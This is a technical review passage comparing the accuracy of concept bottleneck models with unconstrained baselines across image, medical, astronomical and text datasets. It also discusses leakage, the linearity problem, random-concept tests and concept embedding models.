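Koh and colleagues called the CBMs' accuracy comparable to that of standard networks. They were comparing their results with the reputation of earlier concept models, which standard networks had outperformed, and they mainly wanted a model that people could correct. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much larger change than any difference in the table. For birds, though, "comparable" is generous, because the sequential model makes 39% more mistakes than the standard network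 and the joint model makes 14% more. Koh and colleagues acknowledged some trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy on CUB, although they saw none overall.

### Why these datasets favour a small gap

Majority voting lets the 112 CUB attributes identify every species, but the annotators' original labels for individual photographs predict the species with only about 37% accuracy.

The CBMs benefited from using the features radiologists grade by as concepts, and from the way Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, prepared the data. The Osteoarthritis Initiative had recorded most of the concepts only for participants with a grade of at least 2 in one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. The concepts then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades. A standard network might have learned to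 tell these grades apart, in which case the CBMs would have compared less favourably on the original five-level task.

The knee CBMs also needed less training data. When Koh and colleagues retrained on random subsets, the sequential CBM with about a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network with all of it. On birds, the joint CBM was only slightly more accurate than the standard network when data were scarce, and the other two CBMs were less accurate at every training-set size. This is consistent with the knee labels being instance-level and the bird labels class-level. The comparison left out the multitask network, so the gains may again come more from the annotations than from the bottleneck.

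Koh and colleagues sketched a mathematical reason why a CBM might need less data. Suppose the input has d normally distributed features. Each of k concepts is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ_C², and the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². An independent CBM fits two linear regressions, one for each step, while the standard model fits a single regression from input to label. Both approach the best possible predictions as the training set grows. Their excess error is how far they still are from those predictions, and for large training sets

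(excess error of CBM) / (excess error of standard model) ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 features, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.10, so the CBM has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to about 0.5. The CBM has lower error because it estimates only 10 effects from the noisy label instead of 1,000.

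This argument assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, which rules out any loss from an incomplete set of concepts. The advantage is also greatest when the concepts are less noisy than the label, which may not be true of the knee data. Two radiologists assigned every grade, and a third reviewed some disagreements, but a single reader supplied eight of the ten concepts.

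A CBM can also do better than a standard network when the test images differ from the training images. Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one type of place for each species. They shuffled the pairing for the test images, so a species always shown on a forest path in training might appear in a coffee shop. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of these birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential one. The joint model's gap was −14.5 points. Many species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background did not predict it well. Koh and colleagues designed this test to penalize models that rely on backgrounds, and they did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

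### A much larger gap on the same birds

More recent figures for CUB look far worse. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* compares a black box with several kinds of CBM on CUB, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2, 37,322 images of 50 animal species) and aPY (about 15,300 images in 32 varied classes). The AwA2 models use the 45 attributes visible in an image. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of task accuracy, in per cent, over five runs.

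| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 89.3 ± 0.0 | 86.6 ± 0.3 |
| Hard CBM, joint | 65.0 ± 0.2 | 85.3 ± 0.2 | – |
| Hard CBM, independent | 64.4 ± 0.1 | 83.6 ± 0.1 | – |
| Soft CBM, joint | 70.8 ± 0.6 | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 79.7 ± 0.7 |
| Soft CBM, sequential | 64.0 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Soft CBM, independent | 63.9 ± 0.1 | 85.2 ± 0.4 | 79.2 ± 0.7 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 71.8 ± 0.5 | 88.0 ± 0.3 | 86.3 ± 0.7 |
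| Autoregressive CBM | 76.1 ± 1.0 | 88.4 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 0.4 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 ± 0.2 | 88.4 ± 0.2 | 86.9 ± 0.4 |
| Soft joint CBM, first penalty | 72.7 ± 0.0 | 87.8 ± 0.0 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Soft joint CBM, second penalty | 72.6 ± 0.0 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 86.0 ± 0.6 |

A probabilistic CBM predicts a distribution for each concept instead of a single value. An autoregressive CBM predicts concepts in sequence, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. IntCEM is a concept embedding model that is trained with interventions. The last two rows use the paper's own method, which penalises information about the image in the concept scores.

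The soft joint CBM has a gap of 21.1 points on CUB, compared with 2.4 points in 2020, although both models use an Inception backbone and the same 112 concepts. About half of the 18.7-point difference comes from a higher baseline score (91.9%, compared with 82.5% in 2020), and the rest comes from a lower CBM score (70.8%, compared with 80.1%).

Training time accounts for most of the difference between the CBMs. The CBM in the table trained for 100 passes through the data. After 1,000 passes, its task accuracy was 8.7 points higher, at 79.5%, which reduces the gap to 12.4 points. Its concept accuracy only rose from 95.6% to 95.7%. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could a label head that was still learning.

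The 21-point gap on CUB is not a reliable measure of the accuracy lost by using named concepts, partly because the baseline's 91.9% is harder to account for. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* describes it as the highest accuracy a CBM can reach when it trains only on class labels, but does not specify its backbone. A stronger backbone or better pretraining could have raised the figure, and neither has to do with using concepts. The other CUB rows are also hard to compare with one another. The probabilistic CBM uses ResNet-18 and 100 passes, IntCEM uses ResNet-34 and 300 passes, and the autoregressive CBM uses Inception and 200 passes. The figures for existing CBMs come from earlier publications, although the paper's own runs agreed with them to within a standard deviation.

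AwA2 and aPY should give cleaner comparisons, because the experiments on them start from precomputed ResNet-18 features. The soft joint CBM's gap is 1.7 points on AwA2 and 6.9 on aPY. The gap is larger with hard scores, at 4.0 to 5.7 points on AwA2. The probabilistic, autoregressive and embedding models come within 1.3 points of the black box on both datasets, and the last two slightly exceed it on aPY.

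On aPY, the penalty on image information raised the soft joint CBM's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.0% or 86.0%, depending on how the researchers computed the penalty. If leakage had been raising accuracy, the penalty would probably have lowered it. The concepts were the same with and without the penalty, so most of the original 6.9-point gap did not come from the choice of concepts. On CUB, the penalty improved every type of CBM by 0.4 to 4.7 points, but on AwA2 it reduced accuracy in 7 of 14 comparisons. The penalty may not work by compressing the scores, because in the soft joint CBM the scores carried more information about the image with the penalty than without it. The modified concept layer also adds random noise to the scores, which may help on its own.

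### Removing concepts from CUB

All of the CUB models so far had the full set of 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft CBMs with different numbers of CUB concepts and found that accuracy depends heavily on the number, especially under independent training, where the head cannot learn to use leaked information. With 22 concepts, the independent CBM classified 47.6 ± 1.0% of the birds correctly. A network with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3 ± 0.3%, so the independent CBM was at least 25.7 points less accurate than the same type of backbone allows.

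Missing information is probably not the whole reason. Parisini and colleagues found that species can be identified with 83.6% accuracy from the true values of 22 CUB concepts. If Espinosa Zarlenga's random selection of concepts allows similar accuracy, the independent CBM falls 36 points short of it. With fewer concepts, more pairs of species differ in only one or two, so a single wrong concept score is more likely to change the predicted species.

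Removing concepts also changes the information in the concept scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* measures this with the oracle impurity score, which compares how well each concept's score predicts the other concepts with how well its true value predicts them. An impurity of zero means no difference. For the soft joint CBM on CUB, impurity was 4.7 with the complete concept set, 13.0 with a random half removed, and 16.3 with the most informative half removed. A small accuracy gap on an incomplete concept set is therefore weaker evidence that the model's accuracy comes from the named concepts.

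In another test, the researchers replaced some concepts with random ones and averaged the soft joint CBM's accuracy over interventions on increasing numbers of concept groups. The average fell slowly at first, from 54.4% with no random concepts to 50.7% with 16, and then to 32.1% with 64. This suggests the full CUB set has a good deal of redundancy. Even with no random concepts, the average is well below the model's 70.8% accuracy without interventions. The researchers attribute this to leakage, since correcting a few randomly chosen concepts can disrupt the extra information in the scores.

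However, adding concepts can lower accuracy. Koh and colleagues dropped eight rare knee concepts partly because including them made the grade predictions worse. The training data had too few positive examples for the network to learn these concepts accurately.

### Variable stars and medical scans

Birds and everyday objects may not represent the fields where people most want explanations. *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) tests CBMs outside image classification. The models sort 18,000 stars and other sources of varying brightness into six types, using data from the Gaia space telescope. The concepts are 12 physical quantities from the catalogue, and in the main experiments they are also the only input. The CBMs therefore don't have to predict concepts from raw data, and they receive the same information as the baselines,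 so any gap has to come from how each model can combine the 12 quantities.

In five-fold cross-validation, an ordinary neural network reached 95.8 ± 0.3% and a hard CBM 94.4 ± 0.4%, a gap of 1.4 points. In a hard CBM, each concept passes through the model as a single named number, without mixing with the others. A hard CBM with a linear head reached only 90.7 ± 0.9%, so the simpler head lowered accuracy by 3.7 points even though the concepts were complete.

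The ordinary network was not a strong baseline, though. Two tree-based methods, random forest and XGBoost, each scored 99.8%, and Yin attributes the hard CBM's 5.4-point shortfall against them to its architecture. A soft CBM reached 99.1 ± 0.3%, 3.3 points better than the ordinary network. On separate test data, the hard CBM and the ordinary network had overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so even the 1.4-point gap between them is uncertain. On the same data, the hard CBM scored 5.7 points below the tree-based methods.

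In medical imaging, two papers from 2026 describe CBMs that come close to unconstrained models. *Beyond Explanation* compares a CBM for ultrasound images, whose concepts clinical experts helped choose, with an ensemble of black-box networks. On test images similar to the training data, the CBM matched the ensemble's high accuracy. Further fine-tuning after interventions gave it a slight advantage in AUROC (the same measure as AUC), but the extra training makes the comparison less even.

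*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) presents a CBM for cancer imaging, where labelling concepts for every patient is expensive. The CBM had concept annotations for 0% to 20% of the data. For patients without annotations, training pushed the predicted concepts towards the distribution expected for their diagnosis. The label head also started from prior clinical knowledge about how concepts relate to diagnoses. The CBM performed close to black-box models on diagnosis and detected concepts better than a matched standard CBM.

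Both results resemble the knee result, probably for a similar reason. Doctors already describe these images using concepts that bear on the diagnosis, so a list of those concepts is likely to contain much of what a network needs. The cancer result calls for more caution. Its concept predictor was trained partly on the diagnosis, so some of the model's accuracy may come from concept scores that reflect the diagnosis directly.

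### Which gaps can be compared

The table lists the gaps for which both models have a published accuracy in per cent, along with the knee result in units of grade. It uses soft joint CBMs where possible because they are the most common choice.

| Source | Dataset and concepts | Baseline | CBM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | CUB, 112 | Standard, 82.5 | Joint, 80.1 | 2.4 |
| Koh and colleagues | CUB, 112 | Standard, 82.5 | Sequential, 75.7 | 6.8 |
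| Koh and colleagues | CUB, 112 | Multitask, 83.8 | Joint, 80.1 | 3.7 |
| Koh and colleagues | CUB, new backgrounds, 112 | Standard, 37.3 | Joint, 51.8 | −14.5 |
| Koh and colleagues | OAI, 10 | Standard, error 0.441 | Joint, error 0.418 | −0.023 grade |
| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* | CUB, 112 | Black box, 91.9 | Joint, 100 passes, 70.8 | 21.1 |
| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* | CUB, 112 | Black box, 91.9 | Joint, 1,000 passes, 79.5 | 12.4 |
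| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* | AwA2, 45 | Black box, 89.3 | Joint, 87.6 | 1.7 |
| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* | aPY, object attributes | Black box, 86.6 | Joint, 79.7 | 6.9 |
| Ragkousis and Parbhoo | CUB, 45 | Unconstrained, 84.4 | Joint, 72.3 | 12.1 |
| Ragkousis and Parbhoo | MIMIC, 18 | Unconstrained, 92.7 | Joint, 83.7 | 9.0 |
| Yin | Gaia, 12 | Neural network, 95.8 | Hard, 94.4 | 1.4 |
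| Yin | Gaia, 12 | XGBoost, 99.8 | Hard, 94.4 | 5.4 |

The first three rows are directly comparable because the models share a backbone, a training set and a tuning procedure, so they give the best estimate of the accuracy gap on CUB with its full concept set. A jointly trained CBM is about 2 to 4 points less accurate than the baseline, depending on whether the baseline also learns from the annotations. A sequential or independent CBM is about 6 to 8 points less accurate.

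The two rows for the 91.9% black box differ only in how long the CBM trained, so the difference between them shows the effect of training length. Neither is comparable with the 2020 rows, because the baselines differ by more than 9 points. The AwA2 and aPY rows use the same type of image feature, but the datasets differ in too many ways for the gaps to show which concepts are better.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's larger gap on CUB may come from using 45 concepts instead of 112, since their baseline is within two points of the standard network from 2020. But their label head and training settings also differed, so the comparison is at most suggestive. The two Gaia rows have the same CBM and inputs, so the 4-point difference between their gaps comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

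## Measured gaps when other models supply the concepts

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, too many for people to label with hundreds of concepts each. In many newer CBMs, a language model generates the concepts and a vision-language model labels the images with them. These CBMs often come within a few percentage points of the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier on the same features. In a common design, though, accuracy stays high even when random strings of letters replace the concepts, so a small gap is weak evidence that the named concepts matter to the prediction.

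### From class names to a prediction

The usual pipeline has four steps.

1. **Proposing concepts.** A researcher gives a language model the name of each class and asks for its visible features. For "dog", the answer might include "a snout", "floppy ears" and "a wagging tail".
2. **Filtering.** The researcher removes duplicates and concepts that match the images poorly.
3. **Scoring.** CLIP turns both images and text into vectors. A concept's score for an image is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector for the concept's name. Some models use this score directly. Others train a concept layer on a different backbone to reproduce it.
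4. **Predicting the label.** A linear head predicts the class from the scores. Its training loss includes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts.

Later designs followed three early ones. Post-hoc CBMs (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou) project a frozen network's features onto one direction per concept, found from labelled examples of the concept or from the vector for its name. A hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a side channel. Label-free CBMs (Oikarinen and colleagues) take their concepts from GPT-3 and train a linear concept layer to match CLIP's scores, which works with any image backbone. LaBo (Yang and colleagues) uses a language model to write many candidate concepts for each class, then selects a subset.

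*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version, PS-CBM. PS-CBM prompts GPT-4o with instructions and four example images from each class, then merges concepts whose scores follow nearly the same pattern across images. For example, airplanes and birds can share the concept "two wings". During training, an image counts as showing a concept only if their similarity score exceeds 0.20 and the concept is on the list for the image's class. A photograph of a dog therefore cannot count as showing "hooves", even if a horse stands behind the dog.

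The concept labels therefore contain some information about the class label. This matters most for concepts that belong to a single class, since a concept label that is positive only for ostriches is nearly the same as the class label "ostrich". PS-CBM limits how many such concepts each class may keep. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues raised the limit from zero to one, and levelled off after two.

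### Concepts from a network's own features

A list written in advance may include concepts the network never learned to detect. Another approach is to look for recurring patterns in a trained network's features and name them afterwards.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, do this with matrix factorisation. They collect the features of n images in a matrix A, with one row per image, and approximate it as UCᵀ, where U and C are smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each column of C is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the mix of concepts that approximately rebuilds one image's features. Their model, UCBM, scores a new image by the similarity between its features and each direction. A gate then subtracts a learned threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero, which removes weak concepts from that prediction.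 One direction seemed to represent a saw blade, because its score fell sharply when the researchers removed the blade from a picture of a chainsaw. The method does not name the directions, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

Newer methods tend to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a feature vector as a longer list of mostly zero values and then rebuilds the original from it. Ideally, each entry in the list responds to one recognisable thing. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), Antonio De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a black-box model's features. A language model that accepts images names the entries and marks which training images show each named concept. They then train a sequential CBM on those annotations, which ties its scores to the names because it learns to predict the annotated concepts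 instead of reusing the original entries. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, uses a language model to rate the resulting concepts, and discards those with low ratings, such as concepts that are hard to see or that describe only the background.

*AnyBottle* keeps the list short by adding one concept at a time. Each round starts with R, the part of a black-box teacher's output that the CBM's current concepts leave unexplained. The teacher and the CBM share the same backbone. The method rates each candidate j by |c_jᵀR| / |c_j|, where c_j holds the candidate's values across all training images, and adds the highest-rated candidate to the list. To save time, it rates only candidates that respond to image regions the teacher uses and the current CBM does not. It names the concepts only after selecting them, when there are at most a few hundred.

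### Gaps on ImageNet and other image sets

Schrodi and colleagues started from trained networks, so the baseline in each case is the original network. The table gives task accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy gap in brackets.

| Dataset | Original network | Label-free CBM | UCBM | UCBM without gate or dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9 | 78.1 (2.8) | 79.0 (1.9) | 79.6 (1.3) |
| CUB | 76.7 | 74.4 (2.3) | 74.6 (2.1) | 74.6 (2.1) |
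| Places-365 | 53.7 | 50.7 (3.0) | 50.9 (2.8) | 51.9 (1.8) |

They also list a post-hoc CBM at 58.8% on CUB, 17.9 points below the original network. This gap probably overstates the accuracy lost to the design, because the post-hoc model had only 112 concepts, while the others had about 200. If it also started from a weaker network, that explains part of the gap.

Zhao and colleagues trained eight earlier CBMs and their own on 11 image datasets, using the same CLIP backbones and data splits throughout. Their baseline is a linear probe, a linear classifier on the backbone's frozen features. The table shows the probe's accuracy and the gap between it and each of five CBMs on two backbones, RN50 (a ResNet) and the larger ViT-L/14. DN-CBM finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder and then names them. VLG-CBM, from *VLG-CBM* (2024), uses an object detector to find concepts in the training images.

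| Model | ImageNet, RN50 | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | Mean of 11, RN50 | Mean of 11, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (accuracy, %) | 72.6 | 84.3 | 76.3 | 86.8 |
| Label-free CBM (gap) | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| LaBo (gap) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| VLG-CBM (gap) | 6.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| DN-CBM (gap) | −0.5 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| PS-CBM (gap) | −1.4 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The means here are calculated from the accuracies on individual datasets because the published RN50 averages do not match them. For LaBo, the published average differs from the calculated mean by more than two points.

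On average, the better annotation-free CBMs are about as accurate as a linear probe. Results on a single dataset are less reliable. On ImageNet, DN-CBM is half a point more accurate than the probe with one backbone and 5.2 points less accurate with the other, and this difference may have as much to do with training settings as with concepts. The ImageNet figures also come from the images used as the development set, so they may be slightly too high for any method tuned on them.

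A linear probe is a modest baseline. With RN50, PS-CBM reaches 74.0% on ImageNet, which is 1.4 points above the probe but 6.9 points below the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that Schrodi and colleagues started from. Much of the 6.9-point gap probably comes from the frozen backbone, which the probe also uses, and not from the concepts.

Comparisons with a tuned backbone are less common. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its CBM beats both a linear probe and a probe whose CLIP backbone was tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. However, the CBM has an extra trainable component that attends to separate patches of the image for each concept. Its advantage could come from this component, which an unconstrained model could also use.

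In MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis acknowledges that black-box models still outperform his method, although it was the most accurate of the CBMs his team compared on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions.

### The linearity problem

In many annotation-free CBMs, both the concept layer and the label head are linear. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* calls the consequence the linearity problem. Let z be the backbone's d features for an image and let C be a matrix with one row for each of K concepts. The scores are s = Cz. If W holds the head's weights, the class totals are

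Ws = W(Cz) = (WC)z.

The two layers thus amount to one linear classifier on the features, with weights WC. Now take any unconstrained linear classifier, with weights V. If C has at least d independent rows, the matrix CᵀC has an inverse, and the head can use the weights

W = V(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ,

which gives WC = V. The CBM then makes exactly the same predictions as the unconstrained classifier. Nothing in this argument depends on what the concepts are called or whether their scores mean anything.

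Two features are enough for an example. Suppose the best classifier depends on z₁ − z₂, and the CBM has two concepts from Roman law, "magistrate", with score z₁ + z₂, and "jurisprudence", with score z₁ − 2z₂. A head that adds one third of the first score to two thirds of the second gets

(z₁ + z₂)/3 + 2(z₁ − 2z₂)/3 = z₁ − z₂.

The prediction is as good as it can be, and the explanation is that the bird is part magistrate and part jurisprudence.

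With fewer concepts than features, the head may only partly match V. It can still reproduce V exactly if every row of V is a combination of the concept directions. Directions taken from the network's own features may nearly meet this condition, which could help explain why UCBM's gap on CUB is 2.1 points with only 200 concepts.

By the same argument, if a CBM made of two linear layers beats a linear probe on the same features (a negative gap), the reason must lie in training. For example, the concept labels may help when examples are few, or the probe may have had poor settings. PS-CBM appears to have this linear form, so its 2.2-point average advantage with RN50 may come from its concept labels, which include class information and the judgements of a second CLIP model.

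### Random words and random concepts

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* tests linear CBMs with irrelevant concepts on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One list contains 2,500 meaningless strings such as "hboxpfschan", more than the 2,048 features a standard ResNet-50 produces. Another contains words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. A vision-language model called SAIL scored the images against each list, and a linear concept layer learned to reproduce the scores from ResNet-50 features. The linear CBMs reached more than 85% accuracy with either list. With relevant concepts from GPT-3, they reached 88.0%, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe.

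Zhao and colleagues cite a similar earlier warning from the paper on LM4CV, another annotation-free CBM, which found that large sets of random concepts could also give high accuracy. This is a concern for several popular designs that use large concept sets. LaBo used an average of 7,900 concepts per dataset in the RN50 comparison and DN-CBM used 8,192, while PS-CBM used 545.

*AnyBottle* includes a related test, though it presents the test as a check on its selection method. It replaces the carefully selected concepts with random ones from the same sparse autoencoder. Unlike random strings, these concepts are real patterns in the features, but nobody chose them for the task. The table gives the gap from the teacher in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that common classes don't dominate.

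| Dataset | Chosen concepts | Gap | Random concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | −0.3 | 185 | −0.2 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | 1.8 | 129 | 1.4 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | −0.3 | 265 | −0.4 |
| Mixed-20 | 76 | 0.3 | 150 | 0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | −1.1 | 231 | −1.0 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | 2.2 | 428 | 11.7 |

On five of the six datasets, the random concepts gave accuracy within 0.6 points of the chosen ones or slightly higher, though the model needed more of them. Careful selection improved accuracy substantially only on skin lesions. Selection also produced shorter lists of concepts, and each concept's strongest examples looked more alike.

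In the table, the method matches or exceeds its teacher on three of the six datasets, although *AnyBottle* claims that it does so across all six. It comes very close on a fourth but is about two points worse on dogs and skin lesions. The teacher receives an average of the features from all parts of the image, while the CBM receives each concept's highest value in any part. Small but telling details may therefore reach the CBM more clearly, which could explain why it sometimes does better.

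*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes detecting irrelevant concepts before training by measuring how concentrated the concept scores are. For each image, the method converts the 100 highest scores to probabilities and computes their entropy. The maximum is ln 100, about 4.61, when all 100 scores are equal. With SAIL on ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law concepts and 4.57 for random strings.

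The measure works much less well with other vision-language models. With CLIP, relevant concepts and Roman law had nearly the same entropy on ImageNet100, at 4.479 and 4.480. On CUB, Roman law had lower entropy than the annotated bird attributes, 4.42 against 4.46, so the measure ranks it as the better vocabulary for birds. The paper's figures support a clear separation only for SAIL and, less strongly, SigLIP, although the paper describes the separation as clear and consistent across models.

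### Limits on the number of concepts

The linearity problem depends on the head being free to combine many concepts. *VLG-CBM* introduced a measure of this freedom, the number of effective concepts (NEC). It is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in W) / (number of classes).

If a class can use only five concepts, its weights in WC must be a combination of five concept directions. In the two-feature example, a head limited to one concept couldn't produce z₁ − z₂. The restriction is much tighter with 2,048 features. Five independent random concept directions would capture on average 5/2,048, or about 0.2%, of the squared length of the direction a class needs. Choosing the best five out of 2,500 would raise this to only about 3%. Real word vectors aren't independent random directions, and a weak overlap may still allow some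 correct predictions, but a low NEC should make irrelevant concepts much less useful.

NEC counts the concepts each class uses, so it can be small even when a prediction depends on thousands of concepts across all classes. Schrodi and colleagues found that the label-free CBM used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for an average ImageNet prediction, while UCBM used 21 of 3,000 with its gate. Removing the gate and its accompanying concept dropout increased the number to nearly 3,000 but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. On Places-365, using 51 concepts instead of 1,825 lowered accuracy by about one point.

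These small losses suggest that most concepts in a large bottleneck contribute little to accuracy. However, the gate selects a different set for each image, so UCBM can still use all 3,000 directions across the dataset. Using few concepts per prediction shortens each explanation but doesn't necessarily limit the model to a few concepts overall.

*AnyBottle* limits both. During training, it repeatedly cuts off the list of concepts at a random point, so the head learns to predict from the first concept alone, the first two, and so on. On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the CBM's full accuracy. On skin lesions, reaching 90% took 135 concepts, and reaching 98% took more than twice as many. The number of concepts needed also varies between images in the same dataset. The model reached 90% confidence on one gorilla picture with two concepts, but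 took 14 to reach 95% on a picture of a polar bear.

De Santis and colleagues allow only five concepts per prediction, partly to keep out unwanted information. MIT's account doesn't include the same model's accuracy without this limit, so it is unclear how much of the model's remaining accuracy gap comes from the limit.

The bird predictions that Zhao and colleagues print show the effect on explanations. In one LaBo prediction, the five most important concepts contributed 0.02 or less each, while the rest together contributed 4.12, so a person reading only the top five would learn almost nothing about the decision. For DN-CBM, the three largest contributions to one prediction came from "sparrow", "Debian" (a computer operating system) and "Turkmenistan". In the PS-CBM examples, the top five concepts accounted for nearly all of the total.

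### A nonlinear layer and a teacher

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* combines two changes in a method called CBM-Suite. The first is a nonlinear concept layer that learns to reproduce the vision-language model's concept scores. It consists of two linear layers with a ReLU between them, which sets negative values to zero. When random strings replaced the relevant concepts, this model's accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by roughly 25 points, while the linear version's accuracy hardly changed.

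The second change is distillation, which trains the CBM's label head to match both the linear probe's class probabilities and the correct labels. If the probe gives a photograph a 60% chance of being a crow and 35% of being a raven, the head learns that the two birds look alike, which it could not learn from the correct label alone. The table shows both changes with the ResNet-50 backbone and SAIL scores, with the gap measured from the linear probe's 91.3%.

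| Concept layer | Distillation | Accuracy, % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 88.0 | 3.3 |
| Linear | Yes | 90.4 | 0.9 |
| Nonlinear | No | 82.3 | 9.0 |
| Nonlinear | Yes | 85.6 | 5.7 |

Making the concept layer nonlinear lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, and distillation recovered 3.3 of them. The complete method is therefore less accurate than the plain linear CBM it replaces, but its accuracy depends more on the choice of concepts. On Places-365, distillation raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still nearly 12 points below the probe's 47.3%.

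Distillation changes only the label head, because the concept layer is already trained. It cannot add information to the scores, so the 3.3 points must come from using the same scores better. Some of the gap without distillation therefore came from how the head was trained. But the distilled head could also be exploiting leakage better, and the paper acknowledges that this needs further study.

The nonlinear layer also solves only part of the problem. Its last step and the label head are both linear, so the head can still combine the concept scores to recover much of what the hidden layer contains. The concepts matter because training to predict their scores shapes that hidden layer. This may explain why accuracy with random strings falls 25 points from about 85% but is still around 60%, on a task where guessing would score 1%.

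The choice of vision-language model also had a large effect. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, the full method's gap was 5.7 points when SAIL scored the concepts and 1.2 when SigLIP did. With SigLIP and a stronger backbone, Meta's Perception Encoder, the gap was 0.4 points (96.1% against 96.6%). However, the random-string comparison used SAIL, so it doesn't show that the models with the smallest gaps depend on their concepts to the same degree.

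### Zero loss through an invertible mapping

Wang, Popel and Sulam (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss*, convert a black-box model into a CBM without changing any of its predictions. Their method, CBM-zero, invertibly maps the model's internal features to a space of concepts, then expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of concepts, which a person can adjust.

The linear case shows why no accuracy is lost. If the original model computes Vz and an invertible matrix M turns the features into scores s = Mz, then

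Vz = (VM⁻¹)s.

A head with weights VM⁻¹ gives the original answer for every image. This is a deliberate use of the same algebra as in the linearity problem.

An invertible mapping preserves all the information in the features, including details that no listed concept describes. If the mapping is linear, it also needs exactly as many scores as there are features. With 512 features and 100 named concepts, the other 412 scores are unnamed and must contain the information the concepts leave out. If all 512 scores are named, some of that information must be in the named scores as leakage. In both cases, the accuracy gap is zero because the mapping keeps all the information, and it would be zero even if the concepts described the task poorly. Wang and colleagues separately report explanations comparable to those of other CBMs, which is the finding that would make the method useful.

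### Text classification

The evidence on text is much thinner. *AnyBottle* covers two tasks, sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and identifying the role of each sentence in a medical abstract (PubMed-20k). Its concepts come from a sparse autoencoder on Google's language model Gemma. With about 94 concepts, the CBM's balanced accuracy on news was 90.4%, 0.2 points below a small neural network trained on the same frozen features. With 100 concepts, it reached 76.0% on medical abstracts, practically equal to that baseline. A fully fine-tuned language model could well be more accurate than either, so these gaps are best read as the accuracy lost to the bottleneck on frozen features. When the teacher was a language model with no training on the task, the CBM beat it by 15.9 points on medical abstracts, but only because the teacher scored about 28%. The concept descriptions were also imperfect.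 When a second language model used them to predict how strongly each concept would respond to new documents, its predictions correlated with the actual values at only 0.47 and 0.53 for the two more accurate CBMs. Both tasks involve choosing from a short list of labels, so they don't measure how much a concept bottleneck would reduce the accuracy of a model that writes open-ended text.

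## Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) gives the label head a vector for each concept instead of a single score. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the design in 2022. In their tests, CEMs matched or beat unconstrained networks, even with an incomplete concept set, and they argued that the design removes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, the vectors can carry information about the image that the named concepts do not cover.

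### From an image to a mixture of vectors

A CEM makes a prediction in five steps.

1. **Shared code.** A backbone turns the image into a vector h, which every concept uses.
2. **Two vectors per concept.** Two small layers compute an active vector, c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺), and an inactive vector, c⁻ = a(W⁻h + b⁻). Each has m numbers. The function a is a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values and leaves positive ones alone. The model computes both vectors for every image, whether or not the concept is present.
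3. **Probability.** A scoring function computes p = σ(w·[c⁺, c⁻] + b) from the two vectors joined together. All concepts share the same w and b. The user sees p.
4. **Mixture.** The concept's final vector is p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.
5. **Label.** The model joins the k mixtures into one list of k·m numbers, and a linear head predicts the label from it.

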